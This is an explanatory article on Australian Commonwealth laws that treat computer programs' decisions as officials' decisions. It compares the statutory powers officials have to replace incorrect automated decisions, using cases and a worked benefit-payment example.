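# Powers to replace decisions made by computer programs under statute

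## Computer-made decisions and the power to replace them

Several Australian Commonwealth Acts allow a computer program to make an official decision, such as registering a doctor or cancelling a welfare payment, and give that decision the same legal force as one made by the minister or department head named in the Act. Such a provision is a computer-decision clause. Some of these Acts also contain a substitution power, which lets the named official replace the program's decision with a new one, called a substituted decision. The trigger is the condition the official must meet before using this power, such as being satisfied that the program's decision is incorrect.

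A case from the employment department shows why an official might want such a power. People on Australian income support must complete tasks known as mutual obligations, and can lose their payments if they don't. Changes to the law in 2022 required a job seeker's circumstances to be considered before any decision to cancel their payments. On 4 December 2024 the department's Secretary (the public servant who runs it, not a minister) told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that payments had been cancelled automatically without this step. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* puts the number of job seekers who lost their income support this way at 964. The Secretary had already paused cancellations under the relevant provision on 4 July.

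That provision is in the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which also contains a clause on decisions made by computer. When a program cancels a payment under that clause, the cancellation legally counts as the Secretary's own, so a Secretary who reports a mistake in it is also legally the person who made the mistake.

### The two parts of a computer-decision clause

Section 6A of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (2024) is about as simple as these provisions get, with only two subsections. The first lets the Secretary arrange for the use of computer programs, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary or another officer may make decisions under social security law. The second provides that a decision that a program makes under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Lawyers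 call this deeming, which means that the statute directs everyone to treat something as true, whether or not it is.

Both subsections are broader than they first appear. According to a note to the first, "decision" covers doing any act or thing, so the subsection applies to routine steps as well as grants and refusals. Under the second, a decision made by a program doing a junior officer's work is treated as a decision of the head of the department, who is therefore responsible for it. The section does not limit the kind of program. A fixed set of rules would qualify, and it seems a machine-learning model would too, though *iDecide* (Perry, 2019), a speech by a Federal Court judge, described governments as relying mainly on rule-based programs.

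Parliament needs to provide for computer-made decisions in statute partly because a public servant's authority to decide does not automatically extend to a machine. Officials normally share their powers by delegation, in which the holder of a statutory power authorises another person to exercise it. Perry warned that a power to delegate to a human may not permit "delegation" to an automated system, and argued that authority to use such systems should be express. Perry also doubted whether delegation is the right concept for automated systems. A human delegate can read a file and reach an independent view, whereas a program arguably never acts independently of its programmer or the agency running it. The barrister Dominique Hogan-Doran took up the same doubts in *Computer says "no"* in 2017 and pointed to section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, which has the same two-part structure as section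 6A.

When Parliament was setting up a national system of electronic health records, an explanatory memorandum on the Federal Register of Legislation justified a clause on computer-made decisions by the number of decisions the system's operator might have to make, especially in registering people online. If an applicant's details matched existing records and there was no cautionary note on file, the system could register that person without any staff member taking part.

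### Answering for a decision that nobody considered

Deeming causes little trouble when the program gets things right. It even helps the affected person, who has an identifiable decision to challenge and an official to hold responsible for it. A wrong decision causes more trouble, because the Secretary is responsible for it but neither the Secretary nor anyone else read the file. If the person asks for reasons, there is no past reasoning to recover, only the input data and the code that processed it. Perry called deeming provisions "highly artificial constructs of decision-making processes" and suggested that the law may need something more sophisticated once the courts start to test them.

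A 2018 tax case, *Pintarich v Commissioner of Taxation*, illustrates the difficulty. An officer of the Australian Taxation Office used an automated system to produce a letter to a taxpayer. The taxpayer paid the lump sum stated in the letter, but the Tax Office kept charging interest. As Perry recounts, two of the three judges held that the Tax Office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter therefore did not bind the Tax Office, which could decide again. The third judge, Justice Kerr, thought that letting an agency disown something it had presented as a decision would overturn basic principles of administrative law. The majority regarded the facts as quite unusual. Perry was less sure, because agencies acquire such technology in order to use it on a very large scale.

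*Pintarich* concerned an officer using a letter-writing system, which differs considerably from a program deciding alone under section 6A. Still, a computer-decision clause appears to rule out the argument that succeeded there, because the statute treats the program's output as a decision whether or not anybody went through a mental process. A person who receives a favourable result can therefore rely on it with more confidence. However, a bad result also counts as a decision, and will generally stand until somebody with authority changes it.

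A computer program may produce many wrong decisions. Hogan-Doran quotes a 2010 speech by Justice Garry Downes, then President of the tribunal that reviewed federal decisions, which identified three sources of error: entering the wrong data, entering the right data wrongly, and programming the computer incorrectly. The first two can spoil a single file, but a programming error affects every file that the faulty code processes. Perry gives the example of Colorado, where an error in a benefits system led to hundreds of thousands of miscalculated Medicaid, welfare and other benefit decisions. The law would treat a department head in that position as having made every one of those decisions.

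### The extra subsection in section 3GC

Section 3GC of the Health Insurance Act 1973, which governs Australia's Medicare scheme, begins like section 6A and then adds a substitution power. It concerns the Register of Approved Placements, a list of doctors in approved training and similar programs. For doctors not yet recognised as general practitioners or specialists, being on the register can determine whether patients receive Medicare benefits for those doctors' services.

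The computer program's work is fairly mechanical. Under the neighbouring sections in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Health Insurance Act 1973* (2023), the Chief Executive Medicare, the official who runs the scheme's payments, must enter an eligible applicant's name and the period and location of the placement. The Chief Executive has 14 days to do this from receiving the application or the training body's notice, whichever arrives later. The Chief Executive must remove a name if the doctor asks, if the training body gives notice that the doctor is not in the program, or if regulations require it, and must first give the doctor at least 14 days' written notice. Section 3GC allows a computer program to take any of these actions and attributes them to the Chief Executive. Under its third subsection, the Chief Executive "may substitute an action" for the computer program's action if satisfied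 that it is incorrect.

Suppose a training college gives notice that a doctor will be at a hospital in Dubbo from February to July, but the program records the placement as ending in April. By May the register shows no current placement. The law treats the Chief Executive as having made that entry, and the third subsection allows the Chief Executive to replace it with the right one. If a staff member had typed in the wrong month by hand, the effect on the doctor would be the same, but the substitution power would not apply, because it covers only actions by a program that the section attributes to the Chief Executive.

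Parliament took two attempts to enact this. The first, the Parliament of Australia's *Health Insurance Amendment (Administrative Actions) Bill 2022* (2022), lapsed because of an election. The second succeeded with the Federal Register of Legislation's *Health Insurance Amendment (Prescribed Dental Patients and Other Measures) Act 2023* (2023), and the provision took effect on 1 November 2023. Section 3GC was still listed in the contents of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Health Insurance Act 1973* (2026) in September 2026. A bill described in The Medical Republic's *Medicare could soon automate ‘administrative action’ on PIPs* (2026) would rename that statute the Medicare Act.

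Section 6A has no equivalent of that third subsection. The social security Secretary still has remedies, because the Act has a separate Part on internal review and general law offers some further ways to remake a decision. But the clause that covers people's income support does not mention error, while the clause that covers a register of doctors' placements deals with it expressly. The stakes do not seem to explain the difference. Parliament has written these clauses one Act at a time, in varying words, and a general law on automated decisions was still only a proposal in September 2026, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, the bill would impose safeguards, such as risk assessments and explanations to the people affected, on automation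 that other laws authorise.

### Override, substitution, reconsideration and tribunal review

At least four steps can change the result of a computer's decision, and they differ in who takes them and when. People often treat these steps as one thing when they talk about "overriding" or "reviewing" a decision.

| Step | Who acts | When | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor override | A front-line worker | Before or when the program's result becomes the decision | The worker's own judgment about the case |
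| Substitution | The official whom the Act names | After the decision | The trigger in the Act |
| Reconsideration | The agency that made the decision | After the decision | Usually a request from the affected person |
| Tribunal review | An independent tribunal | After the decision, often after reconsideration | An application by the affected person |

A program might set a support payment from an assessor's answers to a questionnaire and produce $300 a week when the right figure is $400. An assessor with an override can immediately reject the $300 and enter $400, so the person never receives a wrong decision. The override is useful in practice because the assessor has just met the person. But it works only if the agency's rules and software permit it, and a substitution power does not guarantee that they will.

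Without an override, $300 becomes the decision. An official can then replace it if the Act provides for substitution, without waiting for a complaint. This makes the power attractive for faults that affect many people at once, most of whom may not know that anything is wrong. But the affected person has no formal part in the process. Section 3GC contains no procedure for applying to have an action replaced and no duty to answer someone who asks. A doctor who spots an error in the register can write to Medicare, but the section does not entitle the doctor to a decision on the letter.

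People can usually demand reconsideration, which takes place inside the agency. A statute that provides for it normally sets out who can apply and how long they have. The Social Security (Administration) Act directs the Secretary to have regard to the importance of the review system and to recipients' need for adequate information about it. The Medical Republic reports that health minister Mark Butler listed internal reconsideration and independent review by a tribunal as distinct safeguards when he introduced the 2026 bill, which would also allow computer programs to administer incentive payments to health providers.

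The tribunal for most federal decisions is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. It conducts merits review, meaning it decides the matter afresh and may replace the agency's decision with its own. Its task is to reach the "correct or preferable" decision, a phrase from a 1979 Federal Court judgment, *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*. If the law allows only one answer in the example, $400, that is the correct decision. If the law lets the decision-maker choose any figure between $350 and $450, the tribunal looks for the preferable one.

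Judicial review is narrower, because the court decides only whether the decision was lawful. Hogan-Doran lists possible grounds for challenging an automated decision, including that the program addressed the wrong question, ignored relevant material, applied a wrong principle of law or skipped a mandatory procedure. If the program in the example ignored a medical report that the law required it to consider, a court could set the $300 decision aside, but it would normally send the matter back to the agency rather than decide the amount itself.

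The word "substitute" causes some of the confusion. Tribunals that replace an agency's decision and officers who reconsider one are also said to substitute their own decisions. Here, "substituted decision" means only a decision that an official makes under a substitution power.

### What the text of the power leaves open

Section 3GC uses the word "may", which gives the Chief Executive a choice. Read literally, the section would let an official conclude that a program had acted incorrectly and still leave the action as it was. The section does not resolve whether the official must act in that situation or can properly decline, a question that matters a great deal to the person affected.

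The section also leaves unclear how replacement fits with time limits and review. It sets no deadline for using the power and does not specify whether a replacement entry operates from the original date or only from the day of the correction. The effective date could determine what happens to several weeks of Medicare benefits for the doctor in Dubbo. A person might also have asked the agency or a tribunal to review the original decision before the official replaces it. They would then need to know whether their challenge continues against the new decision or whether they have to start again.

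The last question is whether officials actually use these powers. An official must find out about a decision before being satisfied that it is incorrect, but the program was meant to spare people from looking at each case. In the employment department, the law on cancellations changed in 2022 and the pause came in July 2024.

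## How the powers are worded

Under section 3GC, the doctor in Dubbo would have to guess about deadlines, effective dates and review. Other Acts settle some of these points and add further conditions. Commonwealth Acts contain at least seven substitution powers, and their terms differ enough that someone who knows one can easily misread another. Each can be described by answering the same nine questions: who may substitute a decision, what that person can replace, what triggers the power, whether the new decision can leave someone worse off, how long the official has, when the new decision takes effect, and what the Act requires for notice, review and public reporting.

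A substitution power does not apply if a person made the final decision with a program's help, even if that person accepted whatever the program produced. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), which helps agencies prepare instructions for new bills, uses "automated decision making" to cover systems that recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data, as well as systems that decide. A system described by that term may therefore not have made the decision.

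The program must also have been working under an arrangement that the Act permits. Section 7C of the *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1989), which covers medicines and medical devices, lets the health department's Secretary arrange for programs to make any decision that the Secretary may make under the Act. An arrangement can be much narrower. The *Arrangement under section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989*, from the medicines regulator, the TGA, names a program called TGA Business Services and specifies the decisions it may make, including certain cancellations of a product's registration. If a program made a decision that no arrangement covered, section 7C would not treat it as the Secretary's decision or let the Secretary replace it. An affected person may therefore be unable to tell from the Act alone whether the power is available. This is easier to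 check in aged care, because section 583 of the *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires a statement on the department's website of which provisions its programs work under.

### What to look for in the text

The person who may replace a computer's decision is usually the person the Act treats as having made it. Under section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII, 1953), the Minister, the Secretary and the Chief Executive Medicare can each arrange for programs to do their work. Whoever made the arrangement is the "responsible person" who may replace the program's decisions. Oddly, a program that the Minister arranges runs under the Secretary's control, but the Minister holds the power to replace its decisions.

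The official may not be able to replace everything the program can do. Section 101B lets a program take "administrative action", which includes making decisions, exercising powers, complying with obligations and doing anything related to these, but the subsection on substitution mentions only decisions. If the program sent a notice to the wrong person, the Act would attribute the notice to the responsible person, but it is doubtful whether that person could replace it under this subsection. Section 3GC, in AustLII's copy, avoids this problem by using "action" throughout. The Aged Care Act's definition of administrative action also includes refusing or failing to act. The System Governor, the office that makes access and funding decisions under that Act (in practice the health department), can therefore apparently treat a program's failure to assign an older person a priority category as something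 it can replace.

The triggers differ mainly in whether they concern the decision or the computer. Under section 3GC, the official must be satisfied that the program's action is incorrect. Section 495B of the Migration Act 1958 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) requires a certificate stating that the program "was not functioning correctly". A program can work correctly and still produce a wrong decision, for example because a clerk typed in the wrong date of birth. The *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) inserted section 541A into the Biosecurity Act 2015. Under that section, an officer can act if satisfied that another decision is "more appropriate in the circumstances", even if the original decision was not incorrect and the program was not faulty.

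Whether the new decision can be worse for the person usually depends on whether the power contains words like "more favourable". Without them, the official can presumably make a decision that is better or worse for the person. Some powers also tie the new decision to the legal basis of the original. Section 101B requires the responsible person to decide under a provision of the same Part or an instrument made for that Part, and section 495B requires that the new decision could have been made under the same provision as the first. An official using either power still has to apply the ordinary criteria.

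Most of the powers contain little on the remaining questions, which concern what happens around the new decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) now asks agencies whether a substituted decision is open to merits review, and how the power fits with any provision under which the same official must personally review somebody else's decision. All seven powers predate that version of the guidance.

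### Six powers compared

In this table, "not stated" means the section contains no rule on the point. Another part of the Act, or the general law, may supply one.

| | Health Insurance Act s 3GC | National Health Act s 101B | Therapeutic Goods Act s 7C | Aged Care Act ss 582, 583 | Biosecurity Act s 541A | Migration Act ss 495A, 495B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of text | Copy from November 2025 | Copy from April 2024 | 14 October 2024 | 1 November 2025 | As enacted in 2021 | 4 June 2026 |
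| Who may substitute | Chief Executive Medicare: s 3GC(3) | Minister, Secretary or Chief Executive Medicare, whoever made the arrangement: s 101B(5) | Secretary: s 7C(3) | System Governor: s 582(4) | A biosecurity officer: s 541A(7) | Minister: s 495B(1) |
| What can be replaced | An action | A decision | A decision | An administrative action, including a failure to act | A decision | A decision |
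| Trigger | Satisfied that the action is incorrect | Satisfied that the decision is incorrect | Satisfied that the decision is incorrect | Satisfied that the action is not correct | Satisfied that the decision is inconsistent with the Act's objects, or that another is more appropriate | Certificate that the program was not functioning correctly |
| Can it be worse for the person? | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | No: s 495B(1)(d) |
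| Time limit | Not stated | Not stated | 60 days, counting the day of the first decision: s 7C(4) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effective date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A day the System Governor specifies, no earlier than the original action; otherwise the day of that action: s 582(5), (5A) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Notice | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | In writing within 14 days: s 583(4) | Not stated | Not stated |
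| Review of the new decision | Not stated | A note refers to Part VIIA | Not stated | Reviewable if the original was: s 557, item 43 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Public reporting | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Numbers and kinds in the annual report: s 583(7) | Not stated | Not stated |

The dates matter because Parliament amends these Acts often. The Federal Register of Legislation has a newer compilation of the Aged Care Act, dated 1 July 2026, and a version of the *Migration Act 1958* from 8 October 2026. Anyone relying on a power should read the compilation in force on the day they need it.

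Aged care has by far the fullest provisions. The other five columns are mostly empty from the time limit down, apart from the 60 days in section 7C and the note in section 101B. But length is an imperfect measure of protection. Under subsection 583(5A), a substituted decision remains valid even if the System Governor provides neither written notice nor instructions on how to ask for reconsideration, the two requirements that most directly help a person who has just received one.

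### Powers to replace an incorrect decision

Four of the six powers in the table depend on an official being satisfied that the program got the result wrong. Three use the word "incorrect" and the Aged Care Act uses "not correct", which probably means the same. It is harder to say what counts as incorrect when the law gives the decision-maker a choice. But for a plain mistake, these powers have the important advantage that the official does not have to find out why it happened.

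Suppose a program sets an older woman's classification level, which affects the funding for her care, one level too low because it never received an assessor's answer. The program processed the data it had correctly, but the System Governor can still replace the classification because the power depends on the result. Any of Justice Downes's sources of error, in the data or in the programming, can trigger it. If a fault affects thousands of files, officials can start replacing decisions once they see that the results are wrong, while engineers are still looking for the cause. In the meantime, the System Governor can also make new decisions without the program under subsection 582(5B).

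These powers protect the accuracy of the scheme, including its use of public money. If the error had put the woman one level too high, the System Governor could have used the same subsection to lower her level. The lower level would have taken effect from the date of the original one, unless the System Governor specified a later day. A person who asks an official to look again at a computer's decision may therefore be taking a risk. Sections 3GC, 101B and 7C do not remove that risk either, although under section 7C it ends after 60 days for the sponsor of a medicine.

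These powers do not cover decisions that are lawful and accurate but harsh. If a program correctly applies a rule to a case that the rule's drafters never imagined, an official may think the outcome is bad but still be unable to call it incorrect. The person affected would then need an exception in the rule, or a reviewer with authority to prefer a different answer.

The powers also apply only after a program has made a decision. Section 583 of the Aged Care Act adds a duty to try to prevent errors, requiring the System Governor to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program takes only action that the System Governor could validly take. A breach of that duty does not by itself invalidate what the program did, but the substitution power is one way to correct an error.

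### Powers with a wider trigger

Biosecurity officers decide what happens to goods and vessels arriving in Australia, and their decisions often depend on conditions at the port. This may explain why section 541A lets an officer replace a program's decision without finding a mistake in it. A program might order fumigation for a container of furniture because of its country of origin. If an officer then learns that fumigation would ruin the furniture and that heat treatment would deal with the pest just as well, the officer can decide that heat treatment is more appropriate. If the power covered only incorrect decisions, the officer would first have to explain what was wrong with fumigation.

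The other ground for replacing a decision is that it is inconsistent with the objects of the Act. A corresponding duty in the same section requires the Director of Biosecurity to take reasonable steps to ensure that computer decisions are consistent with those objects. The Director must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a program decides on grounds that a biosecurity officer could have used. Section 20A of the Imported Food Control Act 1992 follows the same model, but gives the power to authorised officers and covers decisions about certificates, inspection advice and food that fails inspection.

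Both sections also expressly address the problem from *Pintarich* by providing that an electronic decision may be made "without any state of mind being formed" on a matter to which it relates.

The wider trigger gives the best protection against rigid results and seems well suited to decisions that involve judgment, but it leaves the affected person with less certainty. An importer whose goods the program has cleared could face a stricter decision because an officer later considers it more appropriate. Section 541A sets no time limit for replacing the decision and does not require the new one to be favourable. An importer with a container on a wharf may be exposed for only a few days, but the same words in a pension scheme would let officials reopen correct payments for as long as the scheme lasted. General legal limits on official discretion would still apply, but the text itself would give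 the pensioner very little protection.

Section 541A also has a protection that applies without anyone using the substitution power. A computer's decision about a thing has no effect to the extent that it is inconsistent with an earlier decision by a biosecurity officer or the Director. If an officer orders on Monday that a container stay where it is, and a program releases it on Tuesday, the officer's order prevails. The rule applies only when the human decision came first, so an officer who disagrees with a program's earlier decision has to use the substitution power.

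### One-way powers: the Migration Act

Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and do related work under the "designated migration law". This is a group of provisions, mainly about visas, that the Minister can extend by legislative instrument. Section 495B lets the Minister replace a program's decision if a certificate under paragraph 271(1)(l), relating to both the program and the decision, states that the program was not functioning correctly. The new decision must be one that the same provision would have allowed, and it must be more favourable to the applicant.

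Under the fourth condition, the Minister can use this power only in the applicant's favour. A visa applicant can therefore report a malfunction without risking a worse decision under section 495B. If a faulty program grants a visa that it should have refused, the Minister would need another power to take the visa away, such as one of the Act's cancellation provisions, which have their own grounds and procedures. The government bears the consequences of the error, at least until it can satisfy those grounds. That seems fair, given that the government chose to use the program and the applicant had no say in it.

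The requirement of a certified malfunction removes much of this benefit. A refusal based on wrongly entered data would probably not qualify, because the program would have functioned correctly. If a developer misunderstands the law and writes code that reliably applies the misunderstanding, officials might disagree about whether that programming error is a malfunction, because the program worked as its developer intended. Section 495B does not define "functioning correctly", and an applicant who thinks the program was faulty cannot use the section without the certificate.

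The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* describes the case of a man it calls Mr D, who had applied for merits review of a visa decision and won. In October 2023, when staff entered the tribunal's decision in the immigration department's records, an automated process cancelled his bridging visa. The regulation behind the cancellation applied to people who had not applied for review in accordance with the law. Mr D had done so, and the Ombudsman described the cancellation as unlawful.

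Under a trigger like the one in section 3GC, an official could replace that cancellation simply because it was wrong. Under section 495B, someone would first have to certify that the program had malfunctioned. If the system had been built to cancel bridging visas whenever staff entered that kind of tribunal result, it might have worked as designed. The cancellation would also have to come under the designated migration law, and Mr D would have to count as "the applicant". Parliament seems to have had in mind a person waiting for a visa and a computer that broke down, and Mr D's situation differed on both points.

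In one respect, though, section 495B is wider than the incorrect-decision powers, because it does not require the first decision to have been wrong. Once there is a certificate, the Minister can substitute any more favourable decision that the same provision would have allowed. If that provision leaves room for choice, an applicant could receive a better result even though the original decision was lawful. The power also operates despite any other contrary Commonwealth law or common law rule. However, the Minister has no duty to consider using it, even if the applicant asks.

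### Who holds the power in practice

The official named in the Act will seldom examine a decision in person. Section 496 of the Migration Act lets the Minister delegate any of the Minister's powers in writing, including the power in section 495B, and the delegate must follow the Minister's directions. The Act is stricter about section 501J, another power that can only be used in the applicant's favour. Section 501J lets the Minister replace a tribunal's decision about a protection visa with a more favourable one if the Minister thinks this is in the public interest. Only the Minister personally can do so, and the Minister must give Parliament a statement of the reasons. Section 495B contains neither requirement. Delegation makes sense there because correcting a malfunction is more routine than overruling a tribunal, but without a reporting rule, people outside the department can't easily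 tell whether its delegates ever use the power.

Aged care law lets the System Governor delegate the power to replace a computer program's decisions more widely than the power to set up the program. Within the health department, the System Governor can delegate the power to set up a program, under subsection 582(1), only to a senior executive. Section 567 lets the System Governor delegate the power to replace the program's decisions, in subsection 582(4), to staff below that level, after considering whether their positions are senior enough. The System Governor can also delegate it to people working for an outside organisation that performs services for a Commonwealth body, after considering their qualifications or expertise. Other sections allow delegation to the heads of Centrelink and Medicare and to the Secretary of the veterans' department, who can pass the power on to their own staff.

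Restricting the first power to senior people is sensible, because one decision to start using a program may affect everybody in the scheme. There are also good reasons to spread the second power widely. If a programming error spoils 10,000 classifications, a handful of executives cannot work through the files, and staff who handle aged care cases every day are more likely to recognise a wrong result. However, the Act permits the System Governor to delegate the power but does not require it. Without a signed delegation, an employee who notices a mistake can only refer it upwards. An affected person or their adviser should therefore ask the agency who currently holds the power, as well as reading the section that creates it.

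The Biosecurity and Imported Food Control Acts avoid that step by giving the substitution power directly to officers. Under the Imported Food Control Act, the Secretary can delegate the Secretary's own functions under section 20A, including arranging for the program, only to senior executives, but an authorised officer needs no delegation to replace a decision. Under the Biosecurity Act, a biosecurity officer may substitute a decision if "a biosecurity officer" is satisfied that the trigger is met. Read literally, this could allow one officer to form the view and another to make the decision.

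The arrangement for medicines falls between these models. A First Assistant Secretary, a senior executive in the health department, signed the TGA's arrangement as the Secretary's delegate for section 7C. That section also contains the substitution power, so one delegation can evidently cover both starting the program and replacing its decisions. This lets the person who knows most about the program act on its mistakes, but the person who chose the program may also be the one judging whether it was wrong.

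### Computer-decision clauses with no substitution power

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act is the only major clause without a substitution power, so it contains no answers to the nine questions.

An Act can also have a substitution power that does not cover most of the decisions its programs make. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets programs make visa decisions, but section 495B allows those decisions to be replaced only when someone certifies a malfunction and a better result for the applicant is available. If a program was working properly but made a wrong decision, the position is much the same as under section 6A. Comparing a substitution power with the clause that authorises the program therefore shows which wrong decisions an official could replace.

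## When a computer's decision counts as incorrect

Four of the substitution powers depend on an official being satisfied that a program's decision is "incorrect" or "not correct". In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects new powers to apply when the official is satisfied that the decision is "not the correct or preferable one", which is the merits review standard. An official using any of these powers must know what being satisfied involves and which faults make a decision incorrect.

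### What it takes to be satisfied

Being satisfied is a state of mind, but the courts set limits on it. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) explains the test. Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance, a social security payment, while working casual shifts at a grocery store. The social security Secretary found that he had under-reported his wages and sent him a notice of debt. The court held that the Secretary must form an opinion about whether a debt exists and how large it is before sending such a notice. The opinion must be reasonable on the information available at the time and rest on a correct understanding of the law. *Chaplin* did not involve a substitution power, but nothing in the wording of these powers suggests a different test.

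The official must also actually hold the opinion. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia examined whether a minister had engaged in an "active intellectual process" before cancelling visas. An official who signs 500 replacement decisions only because the IT branch sent them risks a challenge on the same ground. The official probably doesn't have to read all 500 files, though. If a programming error cuts the payment of everybody with two children, proof of the error and a reliable list of those families could satisfy a reasonable official that every decision on the list is incorrect.

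A second computer program probably cannot use the substitution power on the official's behalf. The Aged Care Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, lists the provisions under which programs may act. The list does not include the substitution power, although rules made under the Act can add provisions to the list.

The requirement of reasonableness allows for honest mistakes of fact. If an official relies on convincing payslips that turn out to be forged, the official's satisfaction was still reasonable when formed. Courts treat mistakes of law more strictly. Huggins explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that Australian courts do not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous provision. They also won't rule on the interpretation built into a program until somebody brings a real dispute. An official may therefore have to decide that a program misreads the law before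 any court has considered the question, and the substituted decision is at risk if the official's reading is wrong.

### One payment and five faults

A hypothetical benefit illustrates which faults make a decision incorrect. It pays $300 a week plus $40 for each dependent child, less 50 cents for each dollar of weekly income above $200. The Secretary may disregard some or all of the income that a person needs for medical costs. Leah has two dependent children and earns $260 a week. Her maximum payment is $380, and the $60 she earns above the threshold reduces it by $30, so she should ordinarily receive $350.

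| Fault | Program's result | Result under the law | Is it "incorrect" or "not correct"? | Is it "not the correct or preferable" decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters Leah's income as $620 | $170 | $350 | Yes | Yes |
| The code takes half of all her income, not just the part above $200 | $250 | $350 | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament raises the threshold to $240 but the code still uses $200 | $350 | $370 | Yes | Yes |
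| The program never considers disregarding $60 that Leah spends on medicine | $350 | Anything from $350 to $380 | Arguable | Yes, if another figure is preferable |
| Leah's employer pays two weeks' wages in one week | $220 | $220 | No | No |

Real benefit programs do this kind of arithmetic. The Department of Social Services gives rate calculators as an example of programs that determine people's entitlements.

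### Wrong data

When the clerk types $620, the program does what its designers intended. It starts with $380, subtracts half of the $420 above the threshold, and pays Leah $170. Someone defending the result could say the decision was correct on the data the program had.

*Chaplin* gives that argument some support. In the court below, Justice Kennett, dissenting, read the youth allowance formula as producing a "single correct answer" that did not vary with the material available to the decision-maker. The High Court of Australia disagreed and treated the formula as instructions to a decision-maker, who must apply them to whatever facts can be established at the time. On that view, two decision-makers with different evidence could reach different figures and both follow the law.

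Bad data can still make a decision incorrect. The court expected decision-makers to use better information once they had it, and did not think a person should benefit from supplying wrong information. The test in the substitution powers is also whether the decision is incorrect, without the qualification "on the data then available". An official with Leah's payslips can see that she received $260, and the formula gives $350 for that amount. That should be enough for the decision to count as incorrect, whether the clerk or Leah made the mistake.

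The official needs to separate a fact that somebody recorded wrongly from one that changed afterwards. If Leah gets a pay rise in August, the July decision was still correct. She may be entitled to a different payment from August, but not through the substitution power.

### Code that misapplies the rule

A programmer who reads "less 50 cents for every dollar above $200" too quickly might write code that takes half of a person's whole income once it passes $200. Leah would then lose $130 instead of $30 and receive $250. This is the clearest case of an incorrect decision, because the data are right but the result differs from what the law requires.

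Faulty code can still make correct decisions, however. A parent of two who earns $180 is below the threshold and gets $380 under both the law and the bad code. In *Chaplin*, the tribunal calculated Mr Chaplin's debt on the wrong assumption that he earned each week's wages on the Sunday, when in law he earned them on the days he worked. The right method produced the same figure, $806.16, and the High Court held that the error was immaterial. An official therefore has to find the files where the error changed the outcome, and cannot simply replace everything the program produced.

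Finding the right rule can take some legal skill. *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the New South Wales Ombudsman, the state's complaints watchdog, describes a state system for suspending driver licences. The system automatically issued a suspension notice if the licence had at least 35 days left to run. With fewer days left, it did nothing until the driver applied for a new licence. One driver expected a six-month suspension and held off renewing, thinking the suspension had begun or soon would. The six months started only when the driver applied for a licence months later.

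No section of the legislation set a deadline for the notice, so an official who compared the program only with the words of the Act might have found nothing wrong. The duty to send the notice within a reasonable time came from the common law, and the Ombudsman suggested that programmers without experience of interpreting statutes might easily have missed it. The transport agency accepted that its code was incorrect, but said it had no power to backdate the suspension and could not fix the code until the next scheduled update.

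### Code that is out of date

Suppose Parliament raises the income threshold from $200 to $240 from 1 July. Leah is now $20 over it, so she is entitled to $370, but the program keeps paying her $350. The code was accurate when the programmers wrote it and has not changed since, but the decisions it makes from July are incorrect because an official must apply the law in force for the period in question. The automated cancellation of job seekers' payments after the 2022 amendments was a real failure of this kind.

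Agencies have to make such changes often. Huggins cites research showing that Parliament amended the Social Security Act 1991 about once a month between 2013 and 2017, and the main income tax Act every 3.4 weeks. Someone had to check each amendment, though most presumably left any given formula unchanged.

Court decisions can also make code outdated, with a wider effect than amendments. An amendment that starts on 1 July normally leaves June's decisions correct, but a court that interprets a provision generally declares what it has always meant. If a court held that "income" in Leah's formula had never included overtime, years of decisions that everyone had thought correct could turn out to be incorrect, and an official could be satisfied that each was incorrect.

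### A discretion that the program never considered

Leah spends $60 of her weekly wages on medicine for her son. The Secretary could disregard all, part or none of that $60, so any payment from $350 to $380 would be lawful. The program pays $350, which is within that range, but it has no step for medical costs, so nobody decided how much of the $60 to disregard.

Lawyers use the term "fettering a discretion" for applying a fixed rule where the law requires someone to consider the individual case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a common view among Australian commentators that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgement need a human. The NSW Ombudsman gives an example from child support. The registrar could choose, in certain circumstances, to deduct payments such as school fees from what one parent owed the other. An automated process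 credited several months of fees and then invited the other parent to object. A tribunal called this "well intentioned" but "legally flawed", and doubted that such automation could be consistent with a discretionary decision.

There is a good argument that Leah's $350 is incorrect. A decision-maker who ignores a discretion has made a legal error, and it would be odd to call a legally defective decision correct. The Aged Care Act's duty to limit programs to valid actions offers some support, because the substitution power is the obvious way to deal with an invalid action that occurs anyway.

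The opposing argument starts from the same Act, which uses "validly" in one section and "not correct" in the section before it. Drafters who choose different words for neighbouring provisions usually mean different things by them. In practice, an official also cannot know that $350 is wrong without first deciding how much of the $60 to disregard. If the official disregards none of it, the payment stays at $350 and there is nothing to replace.

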